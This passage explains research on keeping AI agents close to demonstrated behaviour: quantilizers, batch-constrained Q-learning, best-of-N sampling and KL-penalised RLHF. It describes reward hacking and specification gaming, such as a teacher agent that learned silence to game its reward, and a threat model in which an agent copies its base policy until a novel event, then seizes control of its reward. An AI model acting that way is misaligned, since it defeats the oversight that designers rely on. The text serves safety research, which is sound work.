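*Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, proposes a way to measure how far an AI has strayed from its examples. In the post's example, an AI learns from sample burritos how probable every possible burrito is. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, but only from the burritos its equipment can make. If the equipment can make one in eight of the burritos that would occur naturally, each of those becomes eight times as likely, so the expected harm can rise at most eightfold. Taylor calls this three bits of unnaturalness, since 2³ = 8. If the equipment can make only burritos that would turn up naturally once in a billion times, the measure is about 30 bits and the limit on harm is practically worthless.

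Taylor noted that any new way of making burritos will produce ones that the old ways were unlikely to produce. A strict limit could therefore paralyse the AI. The measure also grows with the number of burritos, so a series of ten independent burritos at three bits each comes to 30 bits.

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) describes a stranger problem. Suppose a burst of cosmic rays has made all food slightly more radioactive, and every example burrito dates from that time. Some of the examples also contain bits of tin foil. By the time the AI starts work, the radiation has faded, so no ordinary burrito matches the examples. But the AI could fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove some of the ordinary carbon, which would bring its radioactivity back up to the expected level. Because some of the examples contained foil, the metal in the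 machines would count as normal variation, and this burrito would score as more natural than an ordinary one.

Armstrong called his example convoluted and unlikely, but it illustrates a general weakness. Example burritos can share an accidental feature that ordinary burritos later lack and that only a clever intervention can restore.

### A threshold on demonstrated actions

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning arrived at a similar restriction for a different reason. In this setting, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions out. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained an agent on a million recorded steps by an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot. The agent soon preferred actions the expert hadn't taken, because it greatly overestimated their value. In ordinary training it would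 have tried those actions and corrected its estimates, but here it couldn't, and it failed to learn the task.

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, lets the agent choose only among actions that resemble the recorded ones. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives a simple version for agents with a fixed menu of actions. An imitation model first estimates *G(a | s)*, the probability that the demonstrator would take action *a* in state *s*. The agent may take an action only if

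*G(a | s) / max G(b | s) ≥ τ*, where the maximum is over all actions *b*

It then takes the permitted action with the highest estimated value. Suppose a kitchen robot has to warm a tortilla, and has learned the following from recordings of cooks:

| Method | Probability | Ratio to the most likely | Estimated value | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | 0.60 | 1.00 | 5 | permitted | permitted |
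| Microwave | 0.30 | 0.50 | 7 | **chosen** | permitted |
| Oven | 0.08 | 0.13 | 9 | excluded | **chosen** |
| Blowtorch | 0.02 | 0.03 | 20 | excluded | excluded |

With τ = 1 the robot copies the most common action and uses the pan, while with τ = 0 it ignores how often each action appears in the recordings and uses the blowtorch. The blowtorch's high estimated value may come from just two recordings in 100, so it could easily be a mistake. If the estimate is correct, though, a robot with τ = 0.3 gives up 13 points.

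The 2019 benchmark used τ = 0.3 on nine Atari games. The rule did better than the other methods tested, but mostly only matched the demonstrator playing without its random mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues had found something similar with simulated robots. Their agent did much better than the recorded expert when that expert acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions, but plain imitation did best when the recordings came from an expert without these errors.

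### What staying within the recordings costs

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent limited to the exact actions in its data can't generalise beyond them. Many methods therefore allow any action that the demonstrator had some chance of taking. Even that may be too strict, because the best action can lie just outside the recorded range. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) finds that allowing nearby actions improves performance if the agent's value estimates are good. Allowing them also makes it easier for the agent to improve once it can practise.

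But a small departure isn't always safe. *RAMAC* (2025) shows that methods that slightly adjust a demonstrated action can produce one outside what anybody demonstrated, especially where the demonstrated range is thin or has a gap. If people walk past a vase on the left or on the right, an agent that shifts slightly towards the middle could hit it.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether agents should avoid unfamiliar actions at all. They start with a choice between two slot machines. The agent learns from recordings of only the first, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine, however good the second one is. Their agent, which has no such penalty, considers many possibilities for the second machine, tries it briefly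 and then settles on the better of the two.

Suppose such an agent uses 10 of its 100 plays to test the second machine. If that machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent can expect 90 wins instead of 50. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the agent can expect 46. On 33 sets of recordings from standard benchmarks, the method did about as well overall as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven. In the more realistic tasks, its advantage was clearest where the recorded behaviour was poor.

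*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly advises strong constraints when data is narrow and says that large, diverse data may allow bolder improvement. These results concern the agent's score, which is a proxy reward. A bad trial on a slot machine wastes one play, but a robot that tries a blowtorch once may burn down the kitchen. The benchmarks therefore show how much performance is lost by keeping to familiar actions, but provide little evidence of how much harm this prevents.

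### Familiar actions in unfamiliar situations

Cooks light the stove in almost every recording. In a kitchen with a gas leak, lighting the stove is still the most familiar action, but it could cause an explosion. The threshold rule can't prevent this because it compares actions only with one another. The most likely action always has a ratio of 1, so it passes in any situation.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version of their method does at least as well as the demonstrator if the environment is deterministic and the agent starts from a situation in the recordings. Their full method also learns two value estimates and gives more weight to the lower one. The estimates tend to differ in unfamiliar situations, so this steers the agent away from them. It doesn't help an agent that is already in an unfamiliar situation, such as a robot in a kitchen when a leak starts.

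Designers could have the robot stop, or ask somebody, whenever its surroundings look unlike the recordings. No two kitchens are identical, so a robot that stopped at every difference could not cook, and someone has to decide which differences matter. Some that matter, such as a gas leak, may not be visible to a camera.

### What counts as a type of action

The lowest permitted probability also depends on how finely the designers divide actions into types. Suppose the kitchen robot's software treats each of ten heat settings on the pan as a separate action, and does the same for the microwave. If cooks use the settings equally often, each pan setting has a probability of 0.06 and each microwave setting 0.03, which makes the oven, at 0.08, the most likely single action. The cooks' behaviour and τ have not changed, but with τ = 0.3 the lowest permitted probability falls from 0.18 to 0.024, so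 the robot switches from the microwave to the oven. With τ = 0.1 it falls from 0.06 to 0.008, and the robot picks up the blowtorch.

Broad types cause a different problem, because they allow dangerous actions along with ordinary ones. If "apply heat" is a single type, it allows the blowtorch as well as the pan. If "rearrange the ingredients" is a type, it allows nanomachines. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that "don't make any nanotech" isn't a natural command. Nanotechnology is hard to specify without examples, and an inventive AI could find similar technologies that nobody would think to rule out.

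Designers could sort actions by their possible consequences, so that all actions that could burn down the house would form one type. But the agent would then have to predict consequences, which a rule about actions is meant to avoid. Even with well-chosen types, permitted steps can combine into a harmful plan.

### Strong search in a narrow class

Suppose the person in the number example was thinking of primes, and the agent learned "odd numbers from 3 to 19". Only two of the nine numbers that fit this rule, 9 and 15, are not prime. But an agent rewarded for choosing numbers with many divisors will choose 15 every time. Yudkowsky warns that a powerful search over plans could fail in the same way. Even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous plans, and an agent looking for the highest score may choose exactly those.

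The threshold rule has this weakness because it always takes the permitted action with the highest estimate. Suppose each permitted action has a 1% chance of being harmful and so overestimated that its estimate is higher than that of every sound action. The agent then has about a 3% chance of choosing a harmful action when three actions are permitted, and about a 63% chance when 100 are.

Yudkowsky suggested two further safeguards. The AI could refer unusual steps and outcomes to a person, though this has the usual problems of human checking. Alternatively, its definition of "familiar" could exclude any option that was the only familiar-looking one with the special property the AI was searching for. A plan that looked ordinary but scored far above every other ordinary plan would then count as suspicious. He noted that this might become circular, because any plan the AI chose would be special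 at least in having been chosen. An agent could also search less hard. If it picked one of the nine numbers at random, it would be wrong two times in nine instead of every time.

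## Sampling from the better part of demonstrated behaviour

An agent that picks uniformly at random from a set of acceptable options is as likely to choose one that people hardly ever use as one they use often. In 2015 and 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that takes into account how often people choose each option. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of every possible action under familiar behaviour, such as how often cooks use each way of warming a tortilla. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and picks among them at random, with common actions still more likely than rare ones.

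For the kitchen robot that learned from cooks, this gives the following probabilities:

| Method | Estimated value | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Microwave | 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Oven | 9 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Blowtorch | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1 |
| *Average value* | | 6.22 | 7.44 | 11.20 | 20 |

With *q* = 0.5, the blowtorch, the oven and the microwave together make up only 0.40 of the cooks' behaviour, so the robot fills the remaining 0.10 with the pan. It then divides each probability by 0.5 so that they add up to 1.

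With *q* = 1, the robot imitates the cooks. As *q* approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that a cook would ever take. It never takes an action that has zero probability in the base, however well that action scores.

Dividing the pan into ten heat settings made the threshold rule more permissive, but it makes no difference to sampling if the settings all get the same score. Their ten probabilities of 0.06 still add up to 0.60, and the blowtorch's probability is still 0.02.

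### At most 1/q times as likely

Let *γ(a)* be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *P(a)* its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off get zero and actions above it get *γ(a)/q*. An action on the cut-off gets something in between. For every action, therefore,

*P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q*

Now suppose that each action also does some hidden harm *c(a)*, zero or more, which the proxy reward leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

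*Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)*

The expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

If people doing a task cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. It reaches that rate only if all the disastrous actions score in the top 1%. If they are equally common at every rank, the rate stays at one in a million. A maximiser will take a disastrous action every time if that action scores highest.

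*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very probably fine, so one can trust the heap without trusting any particular apple.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit. An agent that makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base would break the limit if all the hidden harm lay in that action. To respect the limit wherever the harm lies, an agent must therefore give each action a probability of at most *γ(a)/q*. The highest-scoring agent that does this is a quantilizer, which gives the best action this maximum, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

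### Choosing again at every step

The limit applies to a single choice. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of *T* steps can make each action 1/*q* times as likely, so a sequence of actions can become (1/*q*)^*T* times as likely. With *q* = 0.1 and ten steps, the sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

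The office assistant may move a meeting by 15 minutes. Suppose people postpone a meeting on one occasion in ten, and postponing always scores best. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then postpones every time. It is certain to postpone ten times in a row, which people would do in only about one in ten billion cases.

A larger *q* may not help much. If an agent has two equally common actions at every step and *q* = 0.5, the top half contains only the better-scoring action, so the agent always takes it, just as a maximiser choosing step by step would.

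Designers can avoid the compounding by having the agent draw and rank whole plans. This brings the factor back to 1/*q* for the entire task but lowers the agent's score. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and is scored on their sum, and people name numbers at random, for an average of 1. If the agent picks each number from the top eighth, both are above 0.875 and the sum averages 1.875. People name such a pair one time in 64, so hidden harm could grow 64-fold. If the agent instead picks from the top eighth of pairs, ranked by their sum, it averages about 1.67, and harm can grow at most eightfold.

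Separate choices are acceptable if they don't affect one another and their harms simply add up. A robot that makes one burrito a day for a different customer, with *q* = 0.1, will on average poison at most ten times as many customers as the cooks would, however long it works. This reasoning fails when the harm comes from a combination of choices, as with the meeting.

### When the demonstrations do hidden good

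So far the hidden part of each action has been harmful or neutral. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens without that assumption. He splits the true objective into the proxy reward *U* and a hidden reward *I*, which is negative for harm the designers left out and positive for benefits they left out. He assumes that the demonstrations are good enough for *I* to average at least −*k* across them. If *I* can never exceed some number *c*, with *c* zero or more, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

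*E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q*

where *E[U]* is its expected proxy reward.

If there are no hidden benefits, *c* is zero and the last term disappears. In the kitchen example, with *k* = 0.5, the guaranteed value is 5.72 for imitation, 6.44 for *q* = 0.5, 6.20 for *q* = 0.1 and −5 for *q* = 0.02, so moderate selection is best. With *k* = 2, imitation has the best guarantee of the four, at 4.22. But designers who don't know the hidden harm won't know *k*. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

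Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset hidden harm in the average. Suppose half the cooks wash their hands and half don't, and the proxy ignores the effects, which are +10 for washing and −10 for not washing. The average effect is zero, so *k* = 0 and the demonstrations look harmless. But skipping the washing saves time and scores higher on the proxy, so a robot with *q* = 0.5 never washes its hands and loses 10 every time. If the effects were +1,000 and −1,000, the average would still be zero, but the robot would lose 1,000 every time.

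If hidden benefits are unlimited, the quantilizer's possible losses are too, and Carey proves that only plain imitation then keeps a guarantee. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit isn't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, depending on the numbers, and never from anything in between. He also shows that an agent can suffer unlimited losses if it always takes the action that best combines proxy reward with resemblance to the demonstrations. With very many actions, each is so rare in the base distribution that it could cause enormous hidden harm without much affecting the average.

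The favourable case is more realistic for some tasks than for others. A cook's choice of pan probably has few large hidden benefits. A doctor's or a politician's ordinary decisions may do great good and great harm that roughly cancel out, and an agent that selects among them could lose the good while keeping the harm.

### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy reward. The true objectives were to drive a car out of a valley as fast as possible, to keep a one-legged robot hopping forward, and to score at pinball without trapping the ball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked recordings of people playing, kept the top fraction *q* (from 0.5 down to 0.01), and trained a neural network to imitate those recordings.

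| Task | Human recordings | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | position to the right | stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | forward lean | leaned forward and fell over | much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | trapped the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

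The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks, but so did imitation, which ignores the proxy reward. Selecting the better recordings clearly helped only in Hopper, where the recordings with the most forward lean also tended to show the best hopping. The flawed proxy was therefore a good guide as long as the agent stayed near human play.

The theory doesn't predict this pattern. Of the three tasks, only pinball met the condition for the guarantee, because trapping the ball could lower the true score and nothing hidden could raise it. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while his networks only approximated one from a limited sample. In pinball, the game score didn't even rise consistently as *q* fell. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games to learn from, compared with about 38 recordings in Hopper. The experiments are also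 small and old, and Carey's networks for the first two tasks had only two layers of 20 units.

### A random base

Some critics object that a quantilizer is hardly different from a maximiser, which is roughly true if the base distribution gives every possible plan the same probability. The robot in the earlier example can combine ten actions into 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps. If one plan in 10¹⁵ delivers the box, the top 1% of plans consists almost entirely of aimless movement, so the robot is fairly safe but useless. To deliver the box reliably, it needs a *q* of about 10⁻¹⁵. The limit then lets harm become 10¹⁵ times as likely, so even a kind of harm found in one plan in a trillion could become certain. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses, so choosing at random does not by itself exempt an agent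 from concerns about power-seeking.

In a base of human behaviour, by contrast, success is common and harm is rare. If a fraction *s* of the base succeeds at the task, *q* can be about as large as *s*. If a fraction *h* does harm, the chance of harm is then at most about *h/s*. For people who deliver the box nine times in ten and break a vase once in a thousand, this limit is about 0.1%. For random plans, *h/s* may be too large to limit the chance of harm at all. The quantilizer's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the base, and even a human base may not be good enough for a task that people hardly ever manage. Taylor et al. call this the main problem with quantilizers, because a random action from the base has to be safe and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task.

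The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model as the base, training it on human writing and asking it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. But the model might write as somebody who wrongly believes they are good. It might also, very occasionally, write as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. If it did this once in 10,000 responses and such responses scored well, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could do it once in every 100. The post concludes that quantilizing increases both power and danger. A commenter replied that quantilizing was never meant to make such a model safer, only to be safer than maximising, and that they worried more about an unsafe base than about the filtering.

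The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer will hand its work to a more dangerous agent. An agent that only has to meet a target might do so by building a maximiser. According to MIRI, a quantilizer is less likely to do this if building a maximiser would be very unusual under the base distribution. But it would be ordinary in an office where engineers routinely write optimising software. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

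### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-*N* sampling, which is already used with language models, is closely related to the quantilizer. A model writes *N* responses, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A response can be chosen only if it is among the *N*, so its chance of being chosen is at most *N* times its probability under the first model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, although it chooses a response outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.

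Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as *N* grows or reverses exactly once. In one test, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the researchers made the proxy misleading only for the responses it scored highest. The true reward rose and then collapsed as *N* grew. They also tested a softer rule, which picks among the *N* responses at random but favours those with higher scores. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, this rule did about 10% better than best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

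They then repeated the test with proxies trained on another model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where the proxy led to reward hacking, they could avoid the decline in true reward by choosing a suitable *N* or a softer rule. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, it was best not to select. To find the right setting, designers need some true scores as well as the proxy's, for example from a slower and better judge.

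*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper's own method, which rejects some responses to keep the result closer to the base model, didn't decline as *N* grew. The paper also proves that how well any method of this kind can do depends on the base model. Let *ε* be the typical error of the scores on the base model's own responses, and let *C* measure how much more likely an ideal policy's responses are under that policy than under the base model. In the worst case, any method falls short of the ideal by at least ¼√*C* × *ε*. If each ideal response is 100 times as likely under the ideal policy as under the base model, the shortfall is at least 2.5*ε*. Using a base model that cuts *C* to a quarter lowers this minimum as much as halving the error in the scores.

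*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses that look atypical of the base model, because the scoring model is most likely to misjudge those. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. A sufficiently constrained agent can still use the same proxy to improve on present performance.

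*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same effect in robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As *N* grew, the selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely. A soft choice among the best of 75 candidates raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when the choice was very soft. The compounding problem also arises when a robot selects movements repeatedly during a task, because the 75-fold limit applies to each selection separately.

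Improving behaviour by sampling takes a lot of computation. Finding a response in the top 1% takes about 100 attempts, and finding one in the top millionth takes about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. For an agent with a long task, each attempt is a complete plan that somebody must be able to simulate and score before the agent acts. A commenter on the post suggested training a second model on the selected responses, much as Carey trained his networks on selected recordings, but the new model may then depart from the distribution the guarantee covers. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

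## Penalising distance from familiar behaviour

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than it is under the base policy. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have more often used a looser restriction that limits only the average departure from the base policy. They measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and usually subtract it from the reward as a penalty.

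### Measuring the distance

Let *γ(a)* again be the probability of action *a* under the base policy, and let *π(a)* be its probability under the agent's policy. The divergence is

*D(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / γ(a)]*

For each action, the logarithm measures how much more often the agent takes it than the base policy would. The sum averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often the agent takes that action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the base policy never takes.

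Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, explain the divergence in terms of evidence. Suppose somebody watches a series of actions and wonders whether the agent or the base policy chose them. If the agent chose them, the divergence is how much evidence of this the actions provide on average. For the kitchen robot that learned from cooks, always using the pan has a divergence of 0.51 nats, because cooks use the pan 60% of the time. Always using the blowtorch, which cooks use 2% of the time, has a divergence of 3.9 nats.

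The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. This version penalises an agent for doing what the base policy rarely does, but penalises it much less for omitting what the base policy often does. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the base policy already uses them. If half of all cooks wash their hands, a robot that otherwise copies them but never washes its hands has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

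### A price on departures

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model. A reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and its predictions become the proxy reward. The base policy is usually the language model as it was before this training. The reward model learned from responses like those of the base policy, so its scores are less reliable for very different responses. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, *λD(π‖γ)*, where λ is the penalty per nat.

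*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

*π(a) ∝ γ(a) e^(R(a)/λ)*

Each action keeps its probability under the base policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward *R(a)*. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. In the kitchen this gives:

| Method | Estimated value | Cooks | λ = 10 | λ = 5 | λ = 2 |
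|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | 5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Microwave | 7 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Oven | 9 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Blowtorch | 20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| *Divergence (nats)* | | 0 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 3.5 |

Under a penalty, the size of a mistake affects the robot's choices even when the ranking of actions stays the same. If the robot mistakenly values the blowtorch at 40 instead of 20, a quantilizer makes the same choices because the ranking hasn't changed. With a penalty of λ = 5, the blowtorch's probability rises from 25% to 95%. As with any soft restriction, a large enough reward, real or mistaken, can outweigh the penalty.

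### Per token or per episode

A language model produces a response one token at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how developers usually give the reward at the end of the response but spread the penalty over its tokens. The penalty at each token is λ times the token's log-probability under the agent minus its log-probability under the base policy. The sum of these differences over a response, averaged over the agent's responses, equals the divergence for the whole response.

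An agent can look close to the base policy at each token and still be far from it overall. An average of 0.01 nats per token is hard to notice, but over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 100 nats. A total of 10 nats, which averages only 0.001 per token over the same length, is enough for one drastic change of course near the beginning. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total distance from the base policy.

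They set a budget for the whole episode, a hard limit on the total divergence. They calculate the divergence for the worst possible series of observations, so that the limit holds however the world responds. They turned to a budget after failing to find a suitable penalty per token. The penalty was outweighed when the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful.

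In their system, the network sets what fraction of its remaining budget to use at each token. The software then mixes the network's own probabilities with those of the base policy in the proportion that uses that amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a compromise used by some developers of RLHF systems, who adjust the weight of the divergence penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target.

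### What ten nats allow

Suppose the base policy behaves in some disastrous way with probability *b*, and the agent does so with probability *a*. A standard inequality, which appears in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026), gives the smallest possible divergence between them:

*D ≥ a ln (a/b) + (1 − a) ln [(1 − a)/(1 − b)]*

A slightly looser version of this is easier to solve for *a*:

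*a ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln (1/b)*

If the base policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and the budget is 10 nats, this gives (10 + 0.69)/20.72, or about 0.52. An agent within its budget can therefore cause the disaster about half the time.

This is possible because the divergence is an average of logarithms. Suppose the agent flips a coin, causing the disaster on heads and copying the base policy on tails. The agent is then 500 million times as likely as the base policy to cause the disaster, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 20. Any other behaviour is half as likely as under the base policy, which contributes −0.7. The average is about 9.7 nats.

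A quantilizer with *q* = *e*⁻¹⁰ also has a divergence of at most 10 nats. But it can make no action more than *e*¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, so the probability of the disaster is at most about 2 in 100,000. The other agent can be over 20,000 times as likely to cause the disaster under the same KL limit.

Reducing the budget gives limited protection, because raising the disaster's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred takes a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Reward hacking remains rare only if it is rare under the base policy and the divergence is small.

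### What an imitator can't rule out

The base policy is usually only an imitation of trusted people, and Cohen and colleagues show that this makes the restriction weaker still.

Suppose cooks never poison a burrito, but an imitator that has watched them gives poisoning a probability of one in 1,000, because it has seen too few examples to rule poisoning out. It is an excellent imitator by the usual measure, since the divergence from the cooks to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent allowed to diverge from this imitator by up to one nat can poison about 22% of burritos, even though its divergence from the cooks is then infinite.

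Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a formal model of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the observed behaviour. It gives a program of *n* bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which favours simple explanations, then discards programs that predict badly or reduces their weight.

Let ξ be this imitator, and let *U* be the agent's utility function, which it tries to maximise. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before. Choose any target *v* below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve. When *E* first happens, there is a policy π whose expected utility exceeds *v* and for which

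*D(π‖ξ) < Δ ln 2*, where *Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d*

Here *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. In the third term, *ξ* is the probability that the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The constant *d* covers the code for planning and for a few "if" statements. The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit, but the proof supports the tighter limit given here.

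The proof pairs every program with a twin that makes the same predictions until some event *E*, such as the first power cut, and then predicts that the cooks will do whatever maximises *U*. Recordings of the cooks made before *E* therefore can't distinguish a program that predicts they will go on as before from its twin. The twin is only Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original program.

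Since every program has a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. When the power fails, the imitator must therefore assign at least that probability to a sudden switch to maximising *U*. An agent that makes the switch is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to behave this way, so the logarithm of the ratio is at most Δ ln 2. The agent can copy the imitator until *E* happens, which uses none of its budget and leaves all of it for the switch.

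With Δ = 30 bits, the penalty for the switch would be at most 21 nats. Nobody has measured Δ for a real model, and code that plans well might be much longer than 30 bits. At 1,000 bits the maximum penalty would be 693 nats, far above the limits that Cohen and colleagues tested. But the agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it goes on maximising *U* afterwards. Over a million actions, 693 nats averages less than 0.001 per action, so a limit that grows with the length of the task will eventually allow the switch.

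Whether the switch is harmful depends on *U*. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent whose proxy reward is highest if it takes control of the reward and keeps people from interfering. The theorem shows only that the budget may fail to exclude this behaviour, not that the best policy within the budget would do it.

### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events unrecorded. If the recordings include a power cut, for example, the agent has to wait for some other event that they don't include, which may take more bits to describe.

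However, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that reaching a particular moment is itself an event. A very short program can specify the moment 10^(10^10), although it lies far beyond any recording. However much data the designers collect, some later moments will be nearly as easy to describe. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

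A neural network may rule out unlikely possibilities that the ideal imitator would keep open. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts at simulated walking and handling tasks. In situations unlike those in the expert recordings, where the networks should have been least certain, the spread of actions they predicted shrank almost to zero.

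The penalty is too strict where the network's predictions have too small a standard deviation. Suppose the network predicts that an expert would turn a robot's wrist to 30°, with a standard deviation of 5°. An agent that turns it to 40° with the same standard deviation has a divergence of 2 nats. If both standard deviations shrink to 0.5°, the divergence rises to 200 nats, even if the network's prediction is a poor guess. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They got much better results by imitating the expert with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recordings.

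### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model in 2024. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. For each of the student's replies, it received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was close to the best of its time, wrote the student's replies and served as the base policy for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

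The teacher learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in return, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which scored 0.5. Silence also shortened the turns, so more of them fitted into a conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could keep this up, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more turns. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget trying to establish the silence and only partly succeeded.

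Most of the penalty came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added very little to the penalty. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without changing the budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3% of comparisons, so the additional budget made the teaching worse.

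The result supports part of the theory. Since *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, a 10-nat budget would keep the agent close to real conversations if the teacher repeatedly said nothing in at least one in 22,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues find that implausible. They conclude that the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them, and that it had amplified a simple pattern to which the model still gave some probability.

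The models in the experiment were too weak to wait for a new event and then take control of their reward, so the experiment doesn't show an agent doing this. It also covers only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four with a 10-nat budget because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

### Taking the lowest credible probability

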